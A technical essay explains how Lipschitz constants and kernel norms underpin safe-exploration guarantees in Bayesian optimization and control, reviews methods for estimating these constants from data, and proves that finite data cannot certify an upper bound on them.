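# Estimating Lipschitz constants and kernel norms from data, and the circularity problem

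## What a regularity constant is and how a safety guarantee uses it

A regularity constant is a number that limits how fast a function can change as its input changes. Engineers and machine-learning researchers use these constants to reason about safety. If a system behaved safely in one situation, and a constant limits how fast safety can change, then the system should also behave safely in situations close enough to that one. The two most common constants are the Lipschitz constant, which limits slope, and the kernel norm, which measures roughness in a broader sense. A typical safety proof requires someone to supply one of these constants, and it holds only if the supplied number is large enough.

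A learning system needs a regularity assumption when it can't safely try everything. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, give the example of a chemical reactor that must never exceed a critical temperature while a program searches for better control settings. Researchers have run the same kind of search on quadrotors and legged robots. The program, or agent, has tried a handful of settings and must judge the rest before using them, which it can't do without an assumption that links the settings it has tried to those it hasn't. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without such an assumption, an untried action might be very good or disastrous, and the agent can't tell which. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise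 states that nobody can certify a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as safe without assuming something about the structure of the system it controls.

### The safety function and its steepest slope

Let x be a situation described by one or more numbers, such as the gains of a controller or the measurements on a medical scan. The safety function f(x) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x, and the risk is 1 − f(x). Plaut and colleagues build their theory on this function. In their setting, the agent meets a long series of situations, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is the product of the chances for each one, so small risks add up. An agent with f = 0.999 in each of 1,000 situations has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

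"Close enough" calls for a distance, d(x, x′), between two situations. With one controller gain it can be the plain difference; with several, people usually take the straight-line distance. The Lipschitz constant of f is then the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of situations x and x′. On a graph, L is the steepest slope between any two points of the curve. Many authors, such as Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, call any number that satisfies the inequality a Lipschitz constant. The smallest one is a fact about f, and every larger number is an upper bound on it. Some functions have no finite constant at all. If f jumps from 0.9 to 0.4 at a single point, two situations on either side of the jump can lie as close together as one likes, and the slope between them grows without limit.

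The constant depends on the distance as well as on f. Recording a length in centimeters instead of millimeters makes L ten times as large. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider a less trivial case: two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and one 3.1 mm. The two usually carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, then size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and a better numerical encoding of the scans would place the two far apart. Such an encoding would preserve the Lipschitz assumption, but building it requires some idea of where the risk jumps.

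### The safe radius

Suppose the agent has tested a situation x₀ and measured the value y. The measurement may be off, but by no more than a noise bound E. The designer requires f to stay at or above a threshold h. For an untested situation x, two facts are available:

f(x₀) ≥ y − E, because the noise is at most E;

f(x) ≥ f(x₀) − L · d(x, x₀), because f falls no faster than L allows.

Put together, they show that x is safe if

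y − E − L · d(x, x₀) ≥ h.

Solving for the distance gives a safe radius of (y − E − h)/L around x₀. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm called LoSBO on this rule. Safe Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a system without testing any unsafe ones. LoSBO starts from a few settings that the user knows to be safe, tests one, adds every setting within the safe radius, and repeats. A proof of a few lines shows that it never tests an unsafe setting if L and E are true upper bounds. This guarantee is deterministic, and it holds even if the statistical model that picks the next test is badly wrong.

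If y = 0.9, h = 0.8 and E = 0, then L = 2 gives a safe radius of 0.1/2 = 0.05. But if the true constant is 10, the value at that distance may be as low as 0.9 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.4. The agent would accept a situation as having a risk of at most 0.2 when the risk might be 0.6. The correct radius is 0.1/10 = 0.01. The agent can't detect the mistake from the calculation, because y, E and h are all correct.

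Overestimating the constant is safe but limits exploration. If the true constant is 2 and a cautious designer enters 10, the radius shrinks fivefold. In a search over six settings, the region that each test opens up then shrinks by a factor of 5⁶, to less than a fifteen-thousandth of its volume, and the agent may never get far from where it began. Noise also shrinks the radius. At L = 2, a noise bound of 0.05 halves it, and a bound of 0.1 reduces it to zero.

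Measuring f(x₀) to within a known noise bound is difficult when f is literally a probability. A single trial either ends in catastrophe or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals f(x₀), which is why Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent never observes f at all. Repeated trials could in principle give an estimate, but many of them might end in catastrophe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, guarantees an estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95 percent confidence after 738 independent trials. If f(x₀) is 0.9, about 74 of those trials would end in catastrophe. Work on safe optimization mostly avoids the problem by letting f be a score that one run can measure, such as a patient's comfort or a controller's performance, which leaves the algebra unchanged.

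### Kernels and the kernel norm

A Lipschitz constant records only the steepest slope. Many safe-learning methods rely instead on the kernel norm, which takes a little more building.

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two situations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), which equals 1 when the two situations coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. A similarity score is a kernel only if each situation can be represented as a vector, perhaps with infinitely many components, so that k(x, x′) is the dot product of the two vectors.

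Hold one argument fixed at a center c, and k(·, c) becomes a bump around c. Multiply several bumps by weights and add them up, and the result is a new function, f(x) = α₁k(x, c₁) + … + αₙk(x, cₙ). The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of all such sums and their limits. Its members are functions, yet they behave like vectors: each has a length, and any two have a dot product. The length of f is its kernel norm, ‖f‖. For a finite sum of bumps,

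‖f‖² = the sum of αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all i and j.

The word "reproducing" refers to a convenient property: the dot product of f with the bump k(·, x) is the value f(x). It follows that f(x) − f(x′) is the dot product of f with the difference between two bumps. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so, as Fiedler shows,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d_k(x, x′),

where d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)) is the length of the difference between the bumps. This has the form of the Lipschitz inequality, with the kernel norm in the place of L and a distance that comes from the kernel. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, rewrite the safety rule accordingly. They take a lower bound on the value at a tested point, subtract B · d_k, where B is an upper bound on ‖f‖, and accept the new point if the result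 is still at least h.

The size of a norm can only be interpreted relative to a kernel. In the earlier example, the function falls from 0.9 to 0.4 between two points 0.05 apart. Under a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.2, d_k between these points is about 0.248, so the function's norm must be at least 0.5/0.248, or about 2. With ℓ = 1, the same fall requires a norm of at least 10.

For the Gaussian kernel, d_k is never larger than the ordinary distance divided by ℓ, so a norm bound B implies a Lipschitz bound of B/ℓ. A norm bound does not imply a Lipschitz bound for every kernel. Fiedler warns that d_k ignores whatever distance the inputs already had, and that a Lipschitz kernel does not directly give Lipschitz functions. For example, the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) has a d_k that shrinks only like the square root of the ordinary distance, and its RKHS contains functions that are infinitely steep at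 a point.

The norm penalizes more than slope. For kernels that depend only on the difference between x and x′, Fiedler and colleagues describe the norm as a "generalized energy" that grows with high-frequency wiggles. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) adds that it reflects a function's magnitude as well as its smoothness. For the Matérn kernels, another popular family, it is equivalent to a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. So a function with one steep stretch can have a much smaller norm than a function with a hundred equally steep stretches, even though their Lipschitz constants are the same. Because the norm also depends on magnitude, designers often bound the norm of a difference rather than the norm of the function itself. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, assumes a known bound B on the norm of the difference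 between a prior model and the true system.

The norm also determines how far to trust a prediction between measurements. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain that kernel interpolation draws the smoothest RKHS function through the data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the kernel as its covariance, makes the same prediction and gives it a standard deviation. With noise-free data, that standard deviation equals the worst error the interpolation can make if f has norm 1. If f has norm B, the worst error is B times as large. An estimate of B that is half the true value therefore makes the error bands half as wide as they should be at every untested point.

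### Local generalization

Sometimes the agent has advice in place of measurements. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, in the way an AI doctor might consult a human one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Local generalization is the assumption that some L satisfies

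|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all x and x′. An agent in x that borrows the action the mentor endorsed in x′ loses at most L times the distance, compared with asking the mentor afresh.

Both terms on the left concern the same situation and differ in the action, whereas ordinary Lipschitz continuity compares two situations. Neither assumption implies the other. If every action's chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.4 beyond a storm front, the safety function jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Local generalization still holds, because the borrowed action does exactly as well as the mentor's own. Conversely, if two actions have chances of success of 1 and 0.5 everywhere, each action's safety is constant. But if the mentor picks the better action to the left of some line and the worse one to the right, an action borrowed from just across the line can differ from the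 mentor's choice by 0.5 in its chance of success.

The second example needs a mentor who errs, because Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization holds with constant 2L if the mentor always picks the safest action and each action's safety has Lipschitz constant at most L. The borrowed action's safety changes by at most L · d between x and x′. At x′, it is at least as safe as the action the mentor would choose at x. That other action's safety also changes by at most L · d between x′ and x, so at x the borrowed action is at most 2L · d less safe than the mentor's choice.

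The agent's safety is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's. With L = 2 and an endorsement from 0.05 away, its chance of staying safe is at most 0.1 below the mentor's, which is a weak guarantee if the mentor's own chance is 0.5. In exchange, the agent can learn without knowing L. Plaut and colleagues show that without the regularity assumption, an agent that asks for help less and less often faces near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even with a flawless mentor who follows a very simple rule.

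### Existence, estimate and certificate

Suppose a safety function's true Lipschitz constant is 10. The weakest claim about it is that some finite constant exists. This rules out jumps and infinitely steep stretches, but it doesn't give a safe radius. Some theory needs only this kind of assumption. Fiedler and colleagues note that results on how fast kernel methods learn require only that the target function belong to a suitable RKHS. For the kernel norm, even a very simple function can fail to have a finite value. A safety function equal to 0.9 everywhere on an interval has a Lipschitz constant of zero but no finite Gaussian kernel norm, because the Gaussian kernel's RKHS on an interval contains no constant function except zero.

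An estimate is a number computed from data that is meant to be close to the true constant. An estimate of 9.5 would be excellent by that standard. But in the running example it gives a radius of about 0.0105, at which f may be as low as 0.795, just below the threshold. The proof does not apply when the estimate is below the true constant, even slightly. An estimator whose errors are spread evenly on both sides of the true constant underestimates it about half the time, however small the errors are.

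A certificate is an upper bound on the constant that holds, with a stated probability, for every function the assumptions allow. If the true constant is 10, then 25 is a poor estimate but a valid certificate, provided there are grounds for it. A guess of 25 without such grounds would keep the agent safe only by luck.

The safe-radius rule needs a certificate, and most published algorithms assume they have one. LoSBO assumes that L is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes the same of B. Stenger and colleagues concede that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant "is not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, but either would normally yield an estimate rather than a certificate. They report that in most practical applications of the kernel methods, people skip the norm and set the error band at a fixed two or three standard deviations.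 This often invalidates the guarantee, though the resulting behavior may still be usefully cautious. A norm set too low can also lead to unsafe tests. Fiedler and colleagues add that estimating L requires measurements of f, and where no violation is tolerable, those measurements already have to be safe.

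## Estimating a Lipschitz constant from observed slopes

The most direct way to estimate a Lipschitz constant L is to take the steepest slope in the data. The slope between two tested inputs is the difference between their measured values divided by the distance between the inputs. L is at least as large as the slope between any two inputs, so if the measurements are exact, the largest observed slope is a lower bound on L. New data can raise this bound but not lower it. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) characterizes the largest observed slope as the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the data.

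The function f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 has Lipschitz constant 2. The slope between x and x′ is (x² − x′²)/(x − x′) = x + x′, which approaches 2 as both points near 1. On a grid with spacing 0.1, the steepest pair is 0.9 and 1.0, so the estimate is 1.9. A spacing of 0.01 gives 1.99. Eleven points drawn at random give an average estimate of 1.75, lower than the 1.9 from eleven grid points, because two of them rarely land close to 1.

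How much the shortfall matters depends on how the estimate is used. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) takes the largest slope over sampled pairs for two families of controllers, one safe and one not, and reports only the ratio of the two estimates. It bases no guarantee on either estimate. In the safe-radius rule, by contrast, using 1.9 instead of 2 makes every radius about 5 percent too large.

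If f is a neural network, software can compute its gradient at any input, and the largest sampled gradient can replace the largest slope. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, point out that this also always gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. On a small network with two inputs, the maximum over a grid of 160,000 points came within 0.001 percent of the exact value, which they obtained from a slower algorithm. They had no exact value to compare with on their largest networks.

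### Noise and false slopes

Suppose each measurement may be off by up to E. Two points a distance r apart can then show a slope of 2E/r even where f is flat. With E = 0.05 and r = 0.001, the false slope can reach 100. More data makes this worse, because the closest pairs get closer and the largest observed slope grows without limit.

The usual correction subtracts the most that noise could have contributed:

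(|y − y′| − 2E) / d(x, x′).

The corrected slope can't exceed L, so its maximum is again a lower bound, though often a weak one. On the grid for x², with E = 0.05 and errors that all happen to be zero, the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.37. It recovers as data accumulate if some close pairs have errors near opposite extremes, because the subtraction then removes only what the noise added.

The correction works only if E is right. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, explains that the estimate still goes to infinity if the user sets E too low, and converges to a number below L if the user sets it too high. For x² with true errors of up to 0.05, setting E to 0.06 keeps the estimate at or below 1.72, however much data arrives. In Huang's experiments, the estimator showed no sign of convergence when the noise bound was 20 percent too large.

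*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) extends the correction to noise in the inputs as well as the outputs. It also guarantees that (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples suffice for an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, where the error is the share of future pairs steeper than the estimated constant. For example, 300 samples are enough to keep that share below 1 percent with 95 percent probability (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05). The guarantee does not limit how much steeper those pairs may be, so the paper's conclusion that the estimate is close to the true constant does not follow.

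### Averaging the noise away

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so there is no bound E to subtract. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, use averaging instead. Their method, LCLS, divides the input space into small cells and takes several measurements in each. It fits a line (or a plane, with more inputs) to each cell's measurements by least squares and returns the steepest slope found.

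For x² with ten cells, the line fitted between 0.9 and 1.0 has a slope of 1.9 if the sample points lie symmetrically and there is no noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically changes that slope by about 0.17 with 100 measurements spread evenly over the cell, and by about 0.017 with 10,000. Unlike the corrected largest slope, the resulting estimate can be above or below L.

LCLS also scales better, since its running time grows linearly with the number of samples, whereas that of methods that compare every pair grows quadratically. In Huang's test on a function of three inputs with bounded noise, LCLS took 8.5 seconds to bring the error below 0.5, and the pairwise method took about 4,000 seconds. The pairwise method needed fewer samples, but Huang had given it the correct noise bound.

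The same work establishes how many samples any estimator needs, however clever. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with d dimensions and sides of length M, and let K be a bound on the second partial derivatives of f, which limit how fast the slope itself can change. Even without noise, an estimator that must come within ε of L for every such function needs at least

n ≥ (MK / 20ε)^d

evaluations, when the straight-line distance measures similarity. With M = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 10 evaluations for one input, a million for six and ten billion for ten. The product MK is roughly the most that the slope can change across the cube, so an estimator has to check about MK/ε places along each axis to be sure of not missing a steeper one. LCLS matches this growth rate up to constant factors, so no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

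With Gaussian noise, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(d+4) as ε shrinks. Halving the error then takes more than 32 times as many samples if f has one input and more than 1,000 times as many if it has six. Strictly, this bound applies to finding a point where f is close to its steepest, using randomly placed samples. Most existing estimators do this as an intermediate step.

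All these results take K as given. The required number of samples grows without limit as K grows, so no finite number is enough for a user who knows nothing about K. Huang shows that a user who knows K can turn the estimate into an upper bound by adding a margin proportional to MK/n^(1/d). In the x² example, the slope of f between two neighboring grid points can differ from the observed slope by at most K/2 times the spacing, which is 0.1. Adding 0.1 to 1.9 gives an upper bound of 2.0, which happens to be exact. But the user cannot learn that K = 2 from the eleven measurements, and a guess of K = 1 would have given 1.95, which is too low.

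### A lower confidence bound and its use as an upper one

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, treats the problem as one of statistical testing. The user can run a random simulation several times at each of k inputs. The outputs at each input are normally distributed around an unknown mean, and the goal is to bound the Lipschitz constant of that mean as a function of the input.

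For a candidate constant λ, the test finds the function with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ that best fits the sample means. It measures the misfit at each input in standard errors, adds up the results, and rejects λ if the total exceeds a cutoff. Keslin sets the cutoff so that the true function's total misfit exceeds it with probability α. To invert the test, one runs it on every candidate and keeps the smallest λ that is not rejected. Since the true function's misfit is within the cutoff with probability 1 − α, this λ is at most L with at least that probability.

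For example, suppose two inputs 0.1 apart have sample means of 0.9 and 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.02. The observed slope is 5. With α = 0.05 and enough runs to estimate the standard errors accurately, the cutoff is about 3.16 standard errors. The best function may therefore narrow the gap of 0.5 by up to 0.063, which gives a lower confidence bound of about 4.4.

Despite its title, the paper proves that this lower bound converges. Keslin states that one can't estimate an upper bound without sampling every input, because L is a supremum over the whole input space. But he suggests raising α, which makes an overestimate more likely, so that "in some sense, for large α" the result bounds L from above.

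This suggestion does not give a safety guarantee. In the example, α = 0.5 raises the result from 4.4 to 4.7. As α approaches 1, the cutoff falls to zero and the result approaches, but never exceeds, 5, the plain slope between the sample means. A large α removes the allowance for noise but adds no allowance for unsampled inputs. Without noise, every α gives the largest observed slope, which is at most L. In Keslin's guarantee, α is an upper bound on the chance of an overestimate, so the actual chance may be close to zero even when α = 0.99.

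### Safety factors and rounding up

A simpler remedy is to multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor r greater than 1. The idea goes back at least to Strongin's 1973 estimator, and engineers use similar factors for other unknown quantities. For example, *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) multiplies an estimated noise bound by a coefficient slightly above 1 "to guarantee a desired safety level".

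For x² on the grid, any factor of at least 2/1.9, or about 1.053, is enough. In general, the factor has to be at least L divided by the largest observed slope, so choosing it correctly requires L. A safety function that equals 0.9 everywhere except for a dip to 0.4 between 0.84 and 0.86 has a steepest slope of 0.5/0.01 = 50. The grid with spacing 0.1 misses the dip, so all eleven measurements are 0.9 and the largest observed slope is 0, which no factor can raise to 50.

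Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, round up the largest observed slope instead of multiplying it. Their algorithm AdaLIPO searches for the maximum of an unknown function, using a fixed list of possible constants, such as the powers of 1.1. After each evaluation, it takes the smallest constant on the list that is at least as large as the largest observed slope. For x², an observed slope of 1.9 rounds up to 1.95, which is still too low. Once the slope between some pair of points exceeds 1.95, the estimate becomes 2.14, which is a true upper bound.

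Malherbe and Vayatis prove that after t random, noise-free evaluations, the estimate is at least L with probability at least

1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2),

with t/2 rounded down. This looks like the probability statement that a certificate needs. But Γ is the chance that two random points have a slope above the last constant on the list that is too small, and this chance depends on f. For x² it is the probability that x + x′ exceeds 1.95, or about 0.0013. Reaching 95 percent confidence then takes about 4,550 evaluations by this formula, although roughly 150 would do in fact. A coarser list helps. With powers of 2, a pair only has to show a slope above 1, so Γ is one half and ten evaluations suffice. The price is an estimate that can be up to twice the true constant.

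In the example with the dip, two random points show the full slope only if both land on the same sloping side of the dip, which has a probability of about 0.0002. The formula then requires about 30,000 evaluations. If the dip is ten times narrower and just as deep, it requires about three million. Someone who doesn't know whether f has a dip, or how wide it is, can't tell which number applies. Malherbe and Vayatis add that the task gets harder with more input variables, because pairs of points with a steep slope between them become exponentially rare.

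### Smoothing the observed slopes

In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) try to give a learning controller a safe starting point using archived data. Their estimator computes the slope between every pair of data points and treats the slopes as draws from a distribution whose upper end is L. It places a small bump on each slope, sums the bumps into a smooth density, and returns the highest slope at which that density is still above a small threshold β. The estimate can exceed the steepest observed slope because the bumps spread past it. "Kernelized" refers to these bumps, and the method does not use the kernel norm. A related approach fits a limiting distribution to the largest slopes only.

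On five test functions with 100 or 500 samples, the estimator overestimated the Lipschitz constant in every run. For one function with a true constant of 8.378, the estimates averaged 8.97 with 100 samples and 8.51 with 500, at β = 0.01. On a simulated pendulum with a true constant of 11.038, the estimator returned 11.511 from 50 samples. This is probably the best evidence that slope estimates can give safe overestimates in practice, at least for functions whose steep regions are wide enough to sample.

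The accompanying theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It covers functions that are twice continuously differentiable, and it assumes that f is as steep within the sampled region as anywhere outside it. With n random samples of q inputs, some pair has a slope of at least

(1 − δ)L − C₀δ

with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)), for every "sufficiently small" δ. To get an upper bound on L from this, one would have to know C₀. The proof takes C₀ from the curvature of f near its steepest point, and how small δ must be depends on how far around that point the same curvature limit holds. So the guarantee contains properties of the unknown function, just as AdaLIPO's contains Γ. The theorem also concerns the raw slopes, which are never above L. It does not show that smoothing carries the estimate past L. The width of the bumps and the threshold determine how far the estimate overshoots,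 and if every sample misses a dip, neither of them reflects how steep the dip is.

### Consistency without a stopping time

Several of these estimators are consistent, meaning that for any fixed function that meets their assumptions, the estimate converges to L as samples fill the input space. Huang and colleagues prove this for LCLS, and Keslin for the lower confidence bound. Requiring consistency excludes estimators whose error never vanishes, such as the corrected slope with an overstated noise bound. Consistency also justifies collecting more data when data is easy to get.

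But consistency doesn't establish when the estimate is good enough to use in a safety argument, because convergence can be arbitrarily slow, at a speed that depends on f. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which uses an estimated constant in a stability proof for networks of connected systems, acknowledges that convergence holds only in the limit and that a limited data set needs a separate confidence bound.

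An estimate that has stopped changing can still be too low. In the example with the dip, the estimate stays at 0 until a sample lands inside the dip, which takes 50 random samples on average. If the dip is a thousand times narrower, it takes 50,000, and a rule that stops after 1,000 samples without a change would stop at 0 about 98 percent of the time. A single rare pair of points can determine the largest slope, whereas a rare value barely changes an average of numbers between 0 and 1. This is why Hoeffding's inequality can bound the likely error in such an average using only the number of samples.

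### Why optimization can tolerate a wrong estimate

AdaLIPO can recover from an estimate that is too low. At each step, it evaluates f at a uniformly random point with some fixed probability. Otherwise it picks a point that could still be the maximum if the current estimate were correct. An estimate that is too low can make it skip the region that holds the true maximum, but the random steps eventually sample that region, and any steeper slope they find raises the estimate. The low estimate delays the search, but the best value found so far remains valid because it was measured directly. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that AdaLIPO converges to the maximum for every Lipschitz function. For functions that fall away steadily from a single peak, its error shrinks at a rate of the same order as if L were known.

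Even in optimization, no fixed number of evaluations guarantees that this will happen. Malherbe and Vayatis also show that for any algorithm and any number of evaluations, some Lipschitz function leaves the best value found arbitrarily far below the maximum. An optimizer that must also certify how close it has come therefore faces a harder problem. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) work out how many evaluations certified optimization takes when a Lipschitz constant is known. Huang points out that a linear function is trivial to maximize when the constant is known, but that certifying the result becomes difficult if the constant has to be estimated too.

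With a hard safety constraint, a low estimate may be corrected too late, because the measurement that would have raised it may come from the accident itself. AdaLIPO's random steps don't solve this, since they would send the agent into the situations it must avoid. Archived data removes the danger of collecting samples, but safety still depends on the estimate. Chakrabarty and colleagues use such data, and their safety proof still requires an overestimate of the Lipschitz constant.

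Recent work on safe control still relies on estimated constants. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes guarantees that rest on a Lipschitz constant and allow no violations, unlike statistical guarantees, which tolerate a small share. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) states that such a constant can be estimated from data with a chosen confidence. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) treats the largest observed slopes as certified upper bounds "under mild density assumptions" and subtracts the chance that these bounds fail from the overall confidence. The subtraction is sound if that chance can be quantified. Dense sampling alone is not enough to quantify it, because it limits the distance from any situation to the nearest sample but not how f behaves between samples.

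*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known Lipschitz constant and calls this assumption reasonable because many estimation methods exist. One of the methods it cites, by Huang and colleagues, gives an upper bound only if the user already knows K.

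## Why finite data cannot certify an upper bound

The upper bounds in the previous section all depended on something the user had to know beforehand, such as a limit K on how fast the slope can change. No estimator can avoid this. For any rule that computes a finite upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from a finite number of measurements, the bound is too low for some Lipschitz function, which can be found with a few lines of algebra.

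### Hiding a spike between the samples

Suppose a user measures f without noise at the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 and gets the value 1 every time. The constant function f = 1 fits these data and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Subtracting a triangular spike of height 1 and half-width 0.004, centered at 0.505, changes the function only between 0.501 and 0.509, where there are no samples. The new function therefore fits the data equally well, but it falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.004, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/0.004 = 250.

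A rule that computes an upper bound U from the data must return the same U for both functions, because their data are identical. If U is below 250, it is wrong for the second function. If U is 250 or more, it is wrong for some narrower tent. A tent of height 1 and half-width w has slope 1/w, so for every finite U, some tent fits in the gap and is steeper than U. For example, a half-width of 0.0004 gives a constant of 2,500.

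If the measurements are not all equal, we can take any Lipschitz function that fits them and add a spike between samples, steep enough to outweigh that function's own slope. More samples shrink the gaps, so a spike of the same height must be narrower and therefore steeper. Assuming that f is smooth doesn't rule this out, because a rounded bump with the same height and half-width as the tent can have infinitely many derivatives, and by the mean value theorem it is at least as steep as the tent somewhere.

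The argument requires untested situations arbitrarily close together. If a controller gain can take only 65,536 evenly spaced values, f can change by at most 1 from one value to the next, so 1 divided by the spacing is a valid upper bound on L without any data. But this bound is useless because the safe radius is (y − E − h)/L, and since y − E − h is less than 1, the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other setting.

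Adaptive sampling, in which each query depends on the earlier answers, fails for the same reason. Suppose we run the procedure on the constant function f = 1 and record where it samples, then place a tent in one of the gaps and run the procedure again on the new function. The first query is the same and gets the same answer, so the second query is the same too, and so on to the last. The procedure ends with the same data and the same U.

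A procedure that picks its queries at random might hit the tent by chance. If the interval is divided into 10,000 equal cells, a run with 100 queries visits at most 100 of them, so at least one cell has at most a 1 percent chance of being visited when f = 1. A tent that fills this cell has a half-width of 0.00005 and a slope of 20,000, and the procedure misses it at least 99 percent of the time. If U is valid with 95 percent probability for every Lipschitz function, then U must be at least 20,000 with at least 94 percent probability, even when f is constant. As the number of cells increases, this lower bound on U grows without limit and the probability approaches 95 percent.

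### Noisy measurements

With noise, two runs on the same function give different data, so the proof has to compare probability distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Suppose each of n measurements has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and two functions differ by at most s everywhere. Then the total variation distance between their data is at most

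s√n / (2σ).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each measurement adds at most s²/(2σ²) to the divergence, whether or not the queries are adaptive. For sample points fixed in advance, *Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2006) gives an exact formula that lowers the limit slightly, to about 0.4·s√n/σ.

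With σ = 0.05 and 100 measurements, a spike of height 0.0001 changes the probability of any event by at most 1 percentage point, even if a sample lands on its tip. This limit depends on the spike's height, not its slope. A spike of that height has a slope of 250 if its half-width is 0.0000004, and 25,000 if it is a hundred times narrower.

Now suppose that U is at least the true constant with probability at least 1 − α, for every Lipschitz f. Take any such f, with Lipschitz constant L, and any number T. Add a spike of height s and slope T + L. The sum, g, has a Lipschitz constant of at least T, because f can cancel no more than L of the spike's slope. If g is the true function, U is therefore at least T with probability at least 1 − α. If f is the true function, that probability can be lower only by the total variation distance:

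P(U ≥ T) ≥ 1 − α − s√n/(2σ).

The left side doesn't depend on s. As s shrinks toward zero with the slope fixed, the last term vanishes, so P(U ≥ T) ≥ 1 − α. This holds for every number T, so U is infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

For α = 0.05, a valid rule must return infinity at least 95 percent of the time, even if f is constant and the user takes a billion measurements. A rule that ignores the data and returns infinity with 95 percent probability and zero otherwise meets the same guarantee.

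The proof also covers trials that record only whether a catastrophe occurred. Changing f by at most s changes the probability of catastrophe in each trial by at most s, so the total variation distance over n trials is at most ns, which also vanishes.

A user may already know from elsewhere that the constant is at most a ceiling M. If we choose the spike so that g has a constant of exactly M, the same steps show that U must be at least M with probability at least 1 − α. So noisy data can't reliably lower that ceiling, even if f is flat.

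### The kernel norm

The kernel interpolant f̂, the smallest-norm function through noise-free data, is a weighted sum of the bumps k(·, xᵢ) centered at the samples. Let g be a function with norm 1 that equals zero at every sample. For any number t, the function f̂ + t·g fits the data exactly as well as f̂ does. By the reproducing property, the dot product of g with the bump k(·, xᵢ) is g(xᵢ), which is zero. So g is perpendicular to f̂, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

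‖f̂ + t·g‖ = √(‖f̂‖² + t²).

The right side grows without limit as t grows, so the data give no upper bound on the norm, only its smallest possible value. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) also states that finite data generally give only an underestimate.

A suitable g exists whenever the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the Gaussian and Matérn kernels. We can build one by taking the bump at an untested point c, subtracting that bump's own interpolant, and rescaling the result to norm 1. For example, suppose the only measurement is 0.9 at x = 0 and the kernel is Gaussian with ℓ = 0.2. The interpolant has norm 0.9 and a value of about 0.55 at x = 0.2. With c = 0.2, g(0.2) is about 0.80. Subtracting 0.5·g from the interpolant lowers its value at 0.2 from about 0.55 to 0.15, but raises its norm only from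 0.9 to 1.03.

Even a small underestimate of the norm can therefore hide a large error in the estimate of f. Wenzel and colleagues use a form of the error bound that shows this. The distance between f and f̂ at x is at most P(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖f̂‖²), where P(x) is the noise-free standard deviation at x. Replacing the unknown ‖f‖ with the computable ‖f̂‖ gives error bands of zero width.

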